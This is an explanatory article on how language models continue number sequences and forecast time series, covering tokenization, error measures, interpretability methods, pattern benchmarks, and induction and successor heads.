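# How language models continue number sequences and forecast time series, and whether the mechanisms can be inspected

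## What does it mean to find the mechanism behind a predicted number?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Its training data is mostly prose and program code, but it can also continue number sequences and forecast a time series (a record of one quantity at successive moments, such as monthly sales) written out as text. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain such abilities by working out which computations in the network produce them. Number tasks suit this research well because people usually know a correct procedure for them, and researchers can test whether the network follows that procedure or reaches the same answer another way.

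The counting order appears many thousands of times in any large collection of text, so a model that has memorised it can recognise it in the prompt "1 2 3 4" and continue with 5. Hardly any text contains "0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4". To reach 5.8 other than by luck, a model has to find the constant difference of 1.4 and add it to 4.4, in whatever form a network does this. The right answer alone doesn't show which method a model used, because a model could also continue "1 2 3 4" correctly by finding the difference of 1 and adding it to 4.

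### From digits to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens rather than characters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens so that typical text takes fewer tokens. But frequency is a poor guide to where to split a number. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give the example of 42235630, which the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3 splits into 422, 35 and 630. Changing one digit can produce an entirely different split.

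Later tokenizers split numbers more regularly, either into single digits or into chunks of three digits cut from the left. *Tokenization counts* (2024) lists single digits for Google's PaLM, for Mistral and for the first two generations of Meta's Llama, and chunks of three for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 3.1 8B also uses chunks of three, according to *IGC* (2025), while *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts Alibaba's Qwen models among those with single digits. Cutting from the left puts the same final digits in different tokens when a number grows by a digit: 234567 becomes 234 and 567, but 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The way numbers are split seems to affect accuracy in practice. *Number Cookbook* (2024) compared models of 0.9 billion parameters with different tokenizers, and single digits gave the best accuracy on integer addition, decimal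 addition and integer multiplication. The gap was smaller in larger models, but two- and three-digit tokens never did better than single digits.

One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. To produce more text, a program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. With single-digit tokens, the answer 5.8 takes three passes, for "5", "." and "8". The model writes the leading digit first, whereas a person adding by hand works it out last. For the step from 1.6 to 3.0, the model has to account for the carry from 6 + 4 when it writes the "3", before it has written any digit after the point.

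The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed throughout this process. They can't store the step of 1.4 in advance, because it is a fact about this particular prompt. When a model picks up a pattern from its context alone, researchers call this in-context learning.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and later sections need only a few of their parts. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers. At each position in the text, a running vector called the residual stream passes through the layers, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, slightly simplified here, as

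$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell ,$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention term comes from several attention heads, which move information between positions: a head computes a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mixture of what those positions hold. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score per token, its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one of them out, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the network run on. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model of 2019 that is still a favourite for such work because it is tiny, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

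### Time series and their error measures

Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* defines forecasting as estimating how a sequence of observations will continue into the future. The number of future steps is the horizon. A trend is a long-term rise or fall, and a seasonal pattern repeats with the calendar, by quarter, month or day of the week. Hyndman distinguishes seasonal patterns from cyclic ones, which rise and fall with no fixed period. Whatever remains after these regular parts is noise, which even a perfect account of the regular parts does not predict. The sequence "0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4" is a pure trend with no noise, so it is much easier to continue than the series a business would want to forecast.

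Forecasts should be compared with a simple baseline. The simplest naive baseline repeats the last observed value for every future step, and the tutorial *ts benchmarking* notes that for many series, including most stock prices, nothing better may be available. A seasonal version repeats the last season. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, cites a finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on a forecast of no change.

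Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and outcome. If the series above continues with 5.8, 7.2 and 8.6, the naive baseline forecasts 4.4 three times. Its errors are 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, so its MAE is 2.8. A model that forecasts 5.8, 7.2 and 8.3 has an MAE of 0.1.

MAE takes one number per step and ignores how sure the forecaster was. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a whole probability distribution. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to $z$, and let $y$ be the value that occurred. Then

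$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]$ is 0 below $y$ and 1 from $y$ upwards. Lower is better. Suppose the outcome is 5.8 and a forecast gives probability one half each to 5.4 and 6.2. Between those two values $F$ is 0.5, which is 0.5 away from the indicator on either side of 5.8, so the score is $0.5^2 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. A vaguer forecast, half on 3.8 and half on 7.8, has the same midpoint and would look just as good by MAE, but its CRPS is $0.5^2 \times 4 = 1.0$. A forecast that put everything on 6.8 would also score 1.0, because for a single certain value CRPS is just the absolute error. As Gruver and colleagues point out, CRPS has a blind spot of its own: it grades each step alone and misses how the errors at successive steps hang together.

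### Tools for looking inside

These scores don't show how the model computes its predictions. To learn that, researchers have to work with activations, the values that the network's components produce during a forward pass.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a model's activations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) applied a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums, to the vectors with which 819 numbers below 1,000 enter GPT-2. The probe recovered the last digit almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 99.9 per cent (0 is chance, 100 is full agreement), but did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9. The first result shows that the last digit is present in an easily readable form, though later layers may not use it. The second shows only that the vectors lack a simple encoding of the remainder, because each number has its own vector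 and a lookup table could match every vector to the correct remainder. More powerful probes can learn to compute a property that the model never encoded, or fit noise. Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control and counting only the accuracy above the control's.

Researchers ablate a component by removing its output or replacing it with an uninformative value, such as its average, and then measure how much the model's performance drops. A large drop shows that the model needed the component on those prompts, but not what the component was computing. The replacement value may also put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. A small drop is even harder to interpret, because another component may have compensated. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) found that they had to ablate around 40 to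 80 attention heads in Llama-2-7B before it failed on most simple sequences such as "1 2 3". They suspect that these heads include backup circuits (a circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task).

Activation patching compares two prompts. Lan and colleagues pair "1 2 3" with a corrupted version, "8 1 4". The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, puts back one component's activation from the intact prompt, and checks how far the original answer returns. With a measure $M$, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, the recovered share is

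$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{intact}}-M_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

If $M$ is 5 on the intact prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the component has restored half of the difference. Unlike ablation, patching tests whether a particular piece of information passes through a particular component. But the result depends on how the prompt is corrupted. "8 1 4" still contains numbers, but not in sequence, so a component that only detects numbers will look irrelevant in this comparison, even if the model needs it.

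All three tools assume that the researcher already has a component or a property in mind. Sparse autoencoders are for the case where nobody knows what to look for. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the method trains a second network to rewrite an activation $h$ as a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and to rebuild $h$ from that list. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-D(z)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

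where $D$ does the rebuilding and $\lambda$ sets the price of using more or stronger features. A feature that is active only on, say, the third member of a rising sequence would be a good lead. It would not be much more than a lead, though, because a feature can help to rebuild an activation without playing any part in the model's own computation. The features also vary from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of them survive a change of random seed. To show that the model relies on a feature, a researcher still has to ablate it or switch it on and watch the output.

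### Four claims about "1 2 3 4"

Researchers on this subject make claims of very different strength, and it is easy to mistake one for another. Lan and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small provide material for all of them.

The weakest claim is that the model predicts accurately. Given four members of a sequence, GPT-2 Small usually puts around 90 per cent or more of its probability on the right next token, within a limited range of values. This result describes only the model's outputs, so it is consistent with any mechanism that produces them. For the circuit experiments, Lan and colleagues kept only prompts on which the model preferred the right answer by at least two to one. That is sensible for studying how the model succeeds, but it means those prompts cannot be used to measure its success rate.

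A stronger claim is that some information can be decoded at some point inside the model. Here the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the computation had stopped there. For most prompts, the correct next member became the top prediction only after MLP 9, the tenth of twelve (counting from zero). So the answer can be decoded from that point on, but it may exist earlier in a form the final matrix cannot decode, since the middle layers need not use the same format as the last one.

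Another claim is that a component is causally necessary. Ablating MLP 9 reduced the model's performance by more than 90 per cent, measured as the gap between the logit of the right answer and that of the sequence's last member. Together with the logit lens result, this is decent evidence that MLP 9 does much of the computation that gets from one member to the next. Necessity alone would not show that. Among the attention heads, the largest loss on numerals (44 per cent) came from ablating a head in the first layer that appears to detect repeated tokens of any kind. The test prompts contained many repeated tokens because phrases such as "born in" recurred with each number. The model needed the head for these prompts, but the head probably has nothing to do with counting.

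The strongest claim is that a stated procedure produces the prediction. Lan and colleagues outline one in which early heads detect the members of the sequence, later heads pass on the most recent member, and MLP 9 supplies its successor. A full explanation should also predict where the model makes errors, and this outline is not specific enough to do so because it doesn't explain how MLP 9 gets from 4 to 5. If the layer holds something like a stored list, the model should fail where the list ends. If it adds one, errors should cluster at carries, such as 19 to 20. GPT-2 Small stops being able to continue number words at twenty, even when the prompt already includes "twenty-", which looks more like a list running out. Errors with numerals are harder to interpret. Between 500 and 600, the model sometimes predicts a whole number such as 524 as one token and sometimes only its first digit, 5,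 so an apparent counting error may come from the tokenizer.

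## How well do language models continue number sequences and other patterns?

Most people would continue 1, 2, 4 with 8, because each number doubles the last. But adding 1, then 2, then 3 also produces 1, 2, 4, and then the next number is 7. Nor are these the only candidates. The formula

$$a(n)=\frac{n^2-n+2}{2}+c\,\frac{(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{6}$$

gives 1, 2 and 4 for $n = 1, 2, 3$ whatever the value of $c$, because the second fraction is zero at all three points. For $n = 4$ it gives $7 + c$, so $c = 1$ leads to 8 and $c = 93$ leads to 100. The same trick works for a sequence of any length, which means that no finite sequence fixes its own continuation.

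A test that marks 8 as right and 7 as wrong therefore measures both whether the model finds the intended rule and whether it computes the next term correctly. Expecting the model to find that rule is less arbitrary because people largely agree on which rules are natural, models learn from text that people wrote, and GPT-3 has a measurable bias toward simple rules. Still, a "wrong" answer may correctly follow a different rule.

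Longer sequences rule out more candidate rules, but they can also mislead. *Where Induction Runs Out* (Ganeshan, 2026) gives the example of the block 0101010 repeated. The first seven terms alternate, but the eighth is another 0, and Ganeshan's program, which keeps the rule with the shortest description, needs 17 terms to find the correct rule. Ganeshan then ran the program on 20,000 sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database with several hundred thousand entries, to search for recurrences, rules that compute each term from a few earlier ones. For 2,780 sequences, it found a recurrence that held over all 30 available terms. For another 1,887, it found one that fitted the opening terms but failed on later ones, and it found no replacement. Extra terms produced a working recurrence for only 29 of these. Ganeshan's headline figure, that 90 per cent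 of sequences with an early fit have no lasting rule, is based only on the 1,887. With the 2,780 included, the share is somewhat under 40 per cent.

A model can give weight to several valid continuations of a sequence, even though its top answer shows only one. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, gave OpenAI models short integer sequences with several valid continuations, along with a list of the possible rules. Token probabilities were available for only one model, text-davinci-003, and only for its five most likely tokens. As far as these probabilities show, the model almost always ranked the other valid continuations above any invalid number.

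### Patterns made of arbitrary symbols

When a sequence uses familiar numbers, it is hard to tell how much a model's success depends on having seen them before, so researchers have also tested patterns without any familiar content. *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was an influential early test. A simple prompt might be "5 3 0, 3 5; 7 6 1, 6 7; 4 8 5,". The rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third, so the answer is "8 4". The harder cases were 800 tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a few pairs of small grids, written out row by row as digits, illustrate a transformation. text-davinci-003 solved 85 tasks and GPT-4 solved 77, while a brute-force search over hand-written grid operations solved 130.

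They then replaced every digit with a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, so that an 8 might become "falls" and a 2 might become "2010". text-davinci-003 still solved 44 tasks on average, so the digits apparently mattered for only about half of its successes. Parts of ARC may have been in the training data, but the replacement makes simple recall much less likely. Models also do very badly on versions of ARC without spaces between the digits, because the tokenizer merges neighbouring cells.

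Mirchandani and colleagues also generated new tasks by combining operations such as reverse, shift, swap and repeat. text-davinci-003 got 75 per cent of these right, or 58 per cent when the tasks used random tokens, and the much smaller text-ada-001 got 39 per cent. These averages are slightly inflated by tasks with no operation, where the model only has to copy its input. The models are several generations old.

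Some of these tests are still hard for newer models. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests models on rules drawn at random from three-state automata, which are about the simplest machines with any hidden memory. The model gets a string of letters with a 0 or a 1 after each letter and has to supply the last digit. Under a simple rule, for example, the digit might be 1 whenever the number of a's so far is even. A baseline program that finds an earlier occurrence of the last three symbols and copies whatever followed it got 91.1 per cent right, and no language model matched it. The best, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, reached 88.7 per cent. GPT-5 reached 83.6 per cent, but was tested on only 30 automata. Always guessing the more common digit would have given 69 per cent.

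GPT-5's accuracy rose sharply, to 96.7 per cent, once the researchers told it that a three-state automaton had produced the string. An exhaustive search through all such automata does about as well. So GPT-5 could work out the particular rule once it knew what kind to look for, but apparently didn't identify that kind of rule by itself.

GPT-5 outperforms copying on some tasks. *CellARC* (2025) uses cellular automata, in which each cell's next state depends on the cell and its neighbours. On one set of 100 tasks, where the examples cover most of the neighbourhoods in the question, GPT-5 got 62.3 per cent right. On a second set, which requires extrapolation, it got 48.1 per cent. An idealised method that always picks the better of two answers, one from a transformer trained for the task and one from a lookup of the neighbourhoods in the examples, got 65.4 per cent on the first set but only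 35.5 per cent on the second. GPT-5 did better than this method only on the set with less to copy, so it must be doing something other than copying there, at least part of the time.

### Integer sequences and memorised answers

The OEIS is an obvious source of test material, but its sequences are all over the web, so models have probably trained on them. *Benchmarking Large Language Models with Integer Sequence Generation Tasks* (O'Malley, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 sequences chosen with this in mind. Half are the oldest entries and half date from after July 2024, and each half has 250 sequences that the OEIS labels easy and 250 it labels hard. The prompt gives a sequence's name and comments but not its terms, and the model has to write a Python program that computes them within a time limit. The benchmark therefore tests programming from a description rather than finding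 a rule from examples. Programs that merely list stored terms score zero. GPT-4o checked for such programs and agreed with a human checker in 95 per cent of cases.

The table gives the percentage of sequences on which a model got every tested term right within four seconds, and the percentage of hard sequences for which it submitted a lookup table.

| Model | Old easy | New easy | New hard | Lookup tables, old hard | Lookup tables, new hard |
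|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.6 | 68.4 | 4.4 | 16.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 66.0 | 3.2 | 47.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | – | 56.8 | 4.4 | – | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 54.8 | 2.0 | – | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 48.8 | 28.8 | 1.2 | 37.2 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.0 | 24.4 | 0.4 | 21.6 | 7.6 |

The weaker models score about 20 points lower on the new easy sequences than on the old ones, while o3 scores six points lower. Memorisation would explain such a gap, but so would a difference in difficulty, since the oldest entries include some very elementary sequences. The lookup tables are better evidence of memorisation, because the prompt doesn't list the terms. A model that writes them into its program is probably recalling them (or making them up), and most models did this far more often for old sequences than for new ones. The date control is also weaker for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet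 4.5, which came out in the second half of 2025 and may have trained on some of the "new" entries. The scores are also an imperfect measure of ability. GPT-5 Pro, nominally the stronger version of GPT-5, scored only 32.8 per cent on the new easy sequences, which looks more like a problem with time or format than with mathematics.

Ganeshan tested the more direct task. Three models were given the first 20 terms of a sequence and asked for the next three, a formula if there was one, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and whether they recognised the sequence. On sequences with a stable recurrence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12 of 17 right, GPT-4o got 8 of 20 and Llama 3.3 70B got 5 of 20. Llama was right on 5 of the 6 sequences it reported recognising and none of the other 14. Claude was right on 8 of the 10 it reported recognising and 4 of the 7 it didn't. GPT-4o did about as well on sequences it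 reported recognising (4 of 11) as on the others (4 of 9). Memorisation may well explain all of Llama's correct answers, but it probably doesn't explain the other two models' results. The samples are tiny, and a model's report that it doesn't recognise a sequence is weak evidence that the sequence was absent from its training data.

Ganeshan also found that confident errors were more common on sequences with a rule than on those where the program had found no lasting rule, and attributes this to recall. Llama's results do little to support that explanation. It made 13 confident errors on the sequences with a rule but got only one recognised sequence wrong, so at least 12 of those errors were on sequences it did not identify as known.

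On the sequences without a lasting rule, all three models usually declined to give a formula: Claude in 11 of 17 cases, GPT-4o in 19 of 20 and Llama in 17 of 19. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025), however, tested GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on sequences ranging from arithmetic series to random integers, and concluded that models tend to find patterns where there are none. Ganeshan's prompt included a set phrase for "no formula found", which may have made it easier for a model to decline.

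Newly generated test sequences can still be ones that models have memorised. *Reasoning Core* (2025) generates recurrences at random and has models recover the formula. One of its published examples begins −1, −1, −2, −6, −24, −120, which is the factorials with a minus sign, a sequence any model will have seen many times. *BeyondBench* (2025) also generates its problems to avoid contamination, but some of its scores may reflect how answers were formatted. On geometric sequences, GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini all averaged exactly 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of 48.99. Those figures arise when a model scores 100 on three of every five variants and 0 on the rest. The benchmark's separate score for following instructions has the same average and spread, so the zeros may be due to answer format. On prime sequences the same models scored between 84 and 96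 per cent.

*IntSeqBERT* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained on the OEIS itself and encodes numbers using their remainders. It still predicted the last term correctly for only 19.1 per cent of 10,000 test sequences, compared with 2.6 per cent for a plain version.

### Direct answers, written reasoning and code

How much anyone can inspect depends on how the model answers. When it answers directly, each token comes from a single forward pass, and the only trace of the computation is in the activations. When it writes out its reasoning first, a reader can check every step, but the model may have reached the answer another way. When it writes a program and a computer runs it, the program is the procedure that produced the number. Anyone can test the program on the given terms or use it to compute much later ones, but this doesn't show how the network came up with it.

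d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, built a system with a similar advantage. Their transformer is not a language model. It takes in the terms of a sequence and outputs a recurrence as a formula. For 1, 2, 4 such a model has to commit itself to, say, $a_n = 2a_{n-1}$ or $a_n = a_{n-1} + n - 1$, and the reader can see which. According to *A Comparison of Recent Algorithms for Symbolic Regression to Genetic Programming* (2024), its developers claimed better results than the built-in functions of Mathematica, a commercial algebra program, both at extrapolating sequences and at finding recurrences.

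The rule a language model states for a sequence does not always produce the number it gives as the next term. Bartsch and colleagues asked for the next number and for the rule, as a Python function, in separate prompts. On sequences with only one valid continuation, GPT-4 got 79 per cent of the numbers right and 59 per cent of the functions. Part of that gap may come from the marking, which required an exact match with the original function. On ambiguous sequences, GPT-4's function reproduced GPT-4's own continuation 82 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for text-davinci-003. In the other cases, the model either did not use the stated rule to get its number or misapplied it.

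Language models often do worse on pattern tasks when they write out their reasoning. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on nine benchmarks and found that direct answers scored 5.1 percentage points higher on average. Gupta and colleagues found the same with their strings of letters and digits, where reasoning cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 84 to 68 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 87 to 74. GPT-5 scored 83.6 per cent under both prompts, but it is a reasoning model and probably reasons internally even when asked to answer directly. *The Curse of CoT* excluded such models because they can't answer directly. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on four games with hidden rules and found that badly structured reasoning lowered their performance too.

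In other tasks, the model is given the rule and the difficulty is in carrying it out. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) trained models to predict what a given program will do. One program counts the steps a Collatz sequence takes to reach 1, where each step halves an even number or triples an odd number and adds one. The model that answered directly was right only for starting values up to 18, and a model with an ordinary scratchpad did no better. A third model, which predicted the effect of one line of code at a time, was right for every tested starting value but one. Its correct answer for 3,038 required 619 correct predictions in a row.

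Early attempts to have models write programs for the rules behind patterns had mixed results. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) found that most models did worse this way than when they answered directly. The programs nearly always ran, but they implemented the wrong rule. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), the model proposed rules in words and turned them into Python, and the system searched for programs that reproduced the given examples. This beat the baselines by a large margin on four datasets. Checking programs against the examples eliminates rules that don't fit, but it can't distinguish between doubling and adding 1, then 2, then 3 when the examples are 1, 2, 4, because both rules fit.

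None of these studies compares all three ways of answering on the same number sequences. The newest comparison of answers with and without reasoning uses proteins, which biologists write as strings of letters. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 predict the next letter at 136 points in real proteins. The model got 25.0 per cent right at a low effort setting and 41.2 per cent at a high one, where it reasoned before every answer. At low effort it reasoned in 38 cases and got 57.9 per cent of them right, against 12.2 per cent of the rest, but the model chose when to reason, and those cases were probably easier. On shuffled proteins it scored 11.8 per cent at high effort. It did no better on reversed proteins, tested at low effort, than on shuffled ones. Since reversing a string preserves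 its repeats, the model was probably relying more on information it had learned about proteins than on a pattern in the string.

### Where models fail

Small models have trouble with rules that combine several operations. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026) gives the sequence 2, 5, 20, 23, 26, 104, 107, 110, 440, 443. The steps repeat in a cycle (add 3, multiply by 4, add 3), so the next term is 446. Neither the differences nor the ratios between neighbouring terms are constant, so finding the cycle requires looking at more than one pair at a time. Llama 3.1 8B failed on this sequence, but two versions with extra training on reasoning tasks solved it.

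Long recurrences are harder for a reason that has nothing to do with language models. Suppose each term depends on the previous $r$ terms, with coefficients that are polynomials of degree $d$ in the position. The recurrence then has $(r+1)(d+1)$ unknown coefficients. A stretch of $n$ terms supplies $n-r$ equations, and if two of them are to be spare as a check, the rule becomes identifiable at

$$n=(r+1)(d+1)+r+2 .$$

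For the Fibonacci numbers, where $r=2$ and $d=0$, this gives 7 terms. A recurrence over six earlier terms with constant coefficients needs 15. Ganeshan found that this count predicted almost exactly when the program would find a rule, except where a simpler rule fitted the opening terms. The program still needed 7 terms after Ganeshan multiplied the Fibonacci numbers by a trillion, so large terms don't make a rule harder to find in principle. They do make the next term harder to compute, and language models get worse at arithmetic as numbers grow.

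When a test gives only examples and asks for the next output, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model failed to find the rule or failed to apply it, as *Inductive or Deductive?* (2024) points out. Two experiments suggest that applying a rule repeatedly is often the harder part. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) trained several kinds of network on cellular automata and tested them on rules absent from the training data. Most could infer a new rule well enough to predict the next state, but accuracy dropped sharply when they had to predict several states ahead. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B the rule, so the model only had to apply it. The task was to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive, and the prompt spelled out the procedure: assume yes, scan from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample.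 The instructions helped on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones.

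## Which parts of a model find the next member of a simple sequence?

A model can continue A B C A B by copying the earlier C, but to continue 1 2 3 it needs something it learned in training, because the 4 doesn't appear in the context. Researchers have found attention heads that specialise in each of these tasks, and they understand the copying heads much better than the counting heads.

### How an induction head copies

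An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies these heads by giving a model the same random string of tokens twice. During the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that came next in the first copy and raises its logit.

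The mechanism depends on how attention weights come about. At each position $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ a key vector $k_j$. Leaving out a scaling factor, position $i$ attends to position $j$ with weight

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m)} ,$$

which is large when the key at $j$ matches the query at $i$.

In A B C A B, the head has to get from the final B, at position 5, to the C at position 3. At the start, position 3 holds only its token, C, and its place in the sequence. Neither links it to B, so a head in the first layer cannot pick it out. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds that link by attending, at every position, to the position just before and copying that token's identity across. Position 3 then holds "C, preceded by B".

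The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 5 comes from the current token, B, and its keys come from the "preceded by" information. The query matches the key at position 3, so the head attends there and copies C to position 5, which raises the logit of C. This works for any tokens A, B and C, even ones that never occurred together in training. The procedure resembles the copying program that outperformed every language model on Gupta and colleagues' random automata, but that program matched the last three symbols, while a basic induction head matches only one.

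In a very small network, this procedure is visible in the weights. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs, to recall which label went with which item. They multiplied out its weight matrices and found little besides the procedure and some noise. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it. The second layer attends according to what the first retrieved, and the output layer produces the token that the second retrieved. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing that a stated procedure produces a prediction, but the model had a vocabulary of only 32 tokens and was trained on a single task.

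Larger models may copy in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads in GPT-2 that use token positions. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position number. The induction head then adds one to this number and attends to the token at that position. Both mechanisms can continue a repeated random string, so passing that test doesn't show which one a model uses.

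### What models lose without induction heads

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They trained and examined 34 transformers and ablated single attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the improvement came from induction heads. They regard the ablations as only suggestive for small models with MLPs, because MLPs and attention heads can jointly produce an improvement. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

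Olsson and colleagues' evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models is mostly about timing. Induction heads form in a short period early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and in-context learning improves sharply at the same time. Another mechanism that forms then could be responsible for part of the improvement. An experiment with the architecture makes a causal link more plausible, at least in small models. One-layer transformers can't form induction heads, which depend on a head in an earlier layer, and they never get much better at in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the keys so that each one could mix in the key of the preceding position, a previous-token head was no longer needed, and one-layer models did develop in-context learning.

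Later studies removed induction heads from larger models. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three Qwen2.5 models on sequences in which matching one token is not enough to predict the next. The sequences consisted of chunks such as "b c a" and "c b a" in random order, so that c is followed by a in one chunk and by b in the other. All three models learned to predict these sequences from the context. When the researchers set the output of all induction heads to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

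Some of the induction heads in later layers attended only to successors, the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, from the right kind of chunk. Saanum and colleagues trace this ability to context-matching heads, which carry information about the preceding tokens forward. When they removed one such head from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to select those from the right chunk. This result is more informative than a drop in accuracy because it shows damage to the specific step that the explanation assigns to the removed head. The researchers repeated some of their experiments on four other models from different families.

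Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability the model gave to the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, this probability fell from 0.42 per cent with the strongest induction head removed to 0.02 per cent with the top 100 removed. In the corresponding Mistral model, it fell from 4.3 to 1.4 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B showed hardly any preference for the next word even before any heads were removed. Removing 100 other heads usually raised the probability, so general damage to the network can't explain the fall.

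However, this experiment selected heads rather crudely. Bajaj and colleagues scored each head by how much of its attention went to the right token in a repeated string, and most heads within a model had similar scores. In the instruction-trained Llama, the average was 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A "top 100" from such a narrow range probably includes many heads that do other work. The researchers also had models repeat lists of 14 letters after seeing examples of the task. Removing high-scoring heads hurt Llama's and Qwen's performance more than removing random ones did, while Mistral and Gemma never learned the task reliably.

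An induction head can continue 5 7 2 5 7 with 2 by copying what followed the earlier 7. It can't continue 1 2 3, because there is no earlier 3 to match. The same kind of copying matters for time-series forecasts.

### Heads that count

A successor head is an attention head that promotes the next member of an ordered series, such as 4 after 3 or April after March. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports them in language models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

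Finding them doesn't require any sequences. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and a separate matrix, the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what it writes when it attends to a token. The search uses only this matrix. For a token $t$ such as "3", let $x_t$ be its vector in the residual stream after the first MLP, and let $W_U$ be the model's final matrix. The product

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,x_t$$

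gives the logits that the head would contribute if it attended fully to "3". If the highest logit among members of ordered series belongs to "4", the head has incremented the 3. Its score is the share of tokens for which this works.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, repeated the search on an 18-layer model, using numbers, letters, days and months. The best head mapped about 80 per cent of tokens to their successors, and the next best about 60 per cent. A head with a high score may still not matter in use, because it may never attend to the numbers in a real text, or its output may be too weak to change the prediction. The researchers therefore ran the model on full sequences and ablated each head in turn. When they ranked the heads by how much ablation harmed the model's predictions, the three with the highest scores came first, third and fifth.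 The heads ranked second and fourth are in layers 3 and 5, well before the successor heads in layers 10, 11 and 13, and may supply them with information. Attribution patching, a faster approximation to ablation, picked the same top head but otherwise agreed poorly with the other methods.

*Successor Heads* reports that these heads increment a number using "mod-10 features", which numbers with the same last digit share. Adding and subtracting these features changed a head's output. Lan and colleagues describe a related result from the same work, in which adding a vector for second place in an order to a vector for months produces a vector that the model decodes as February.

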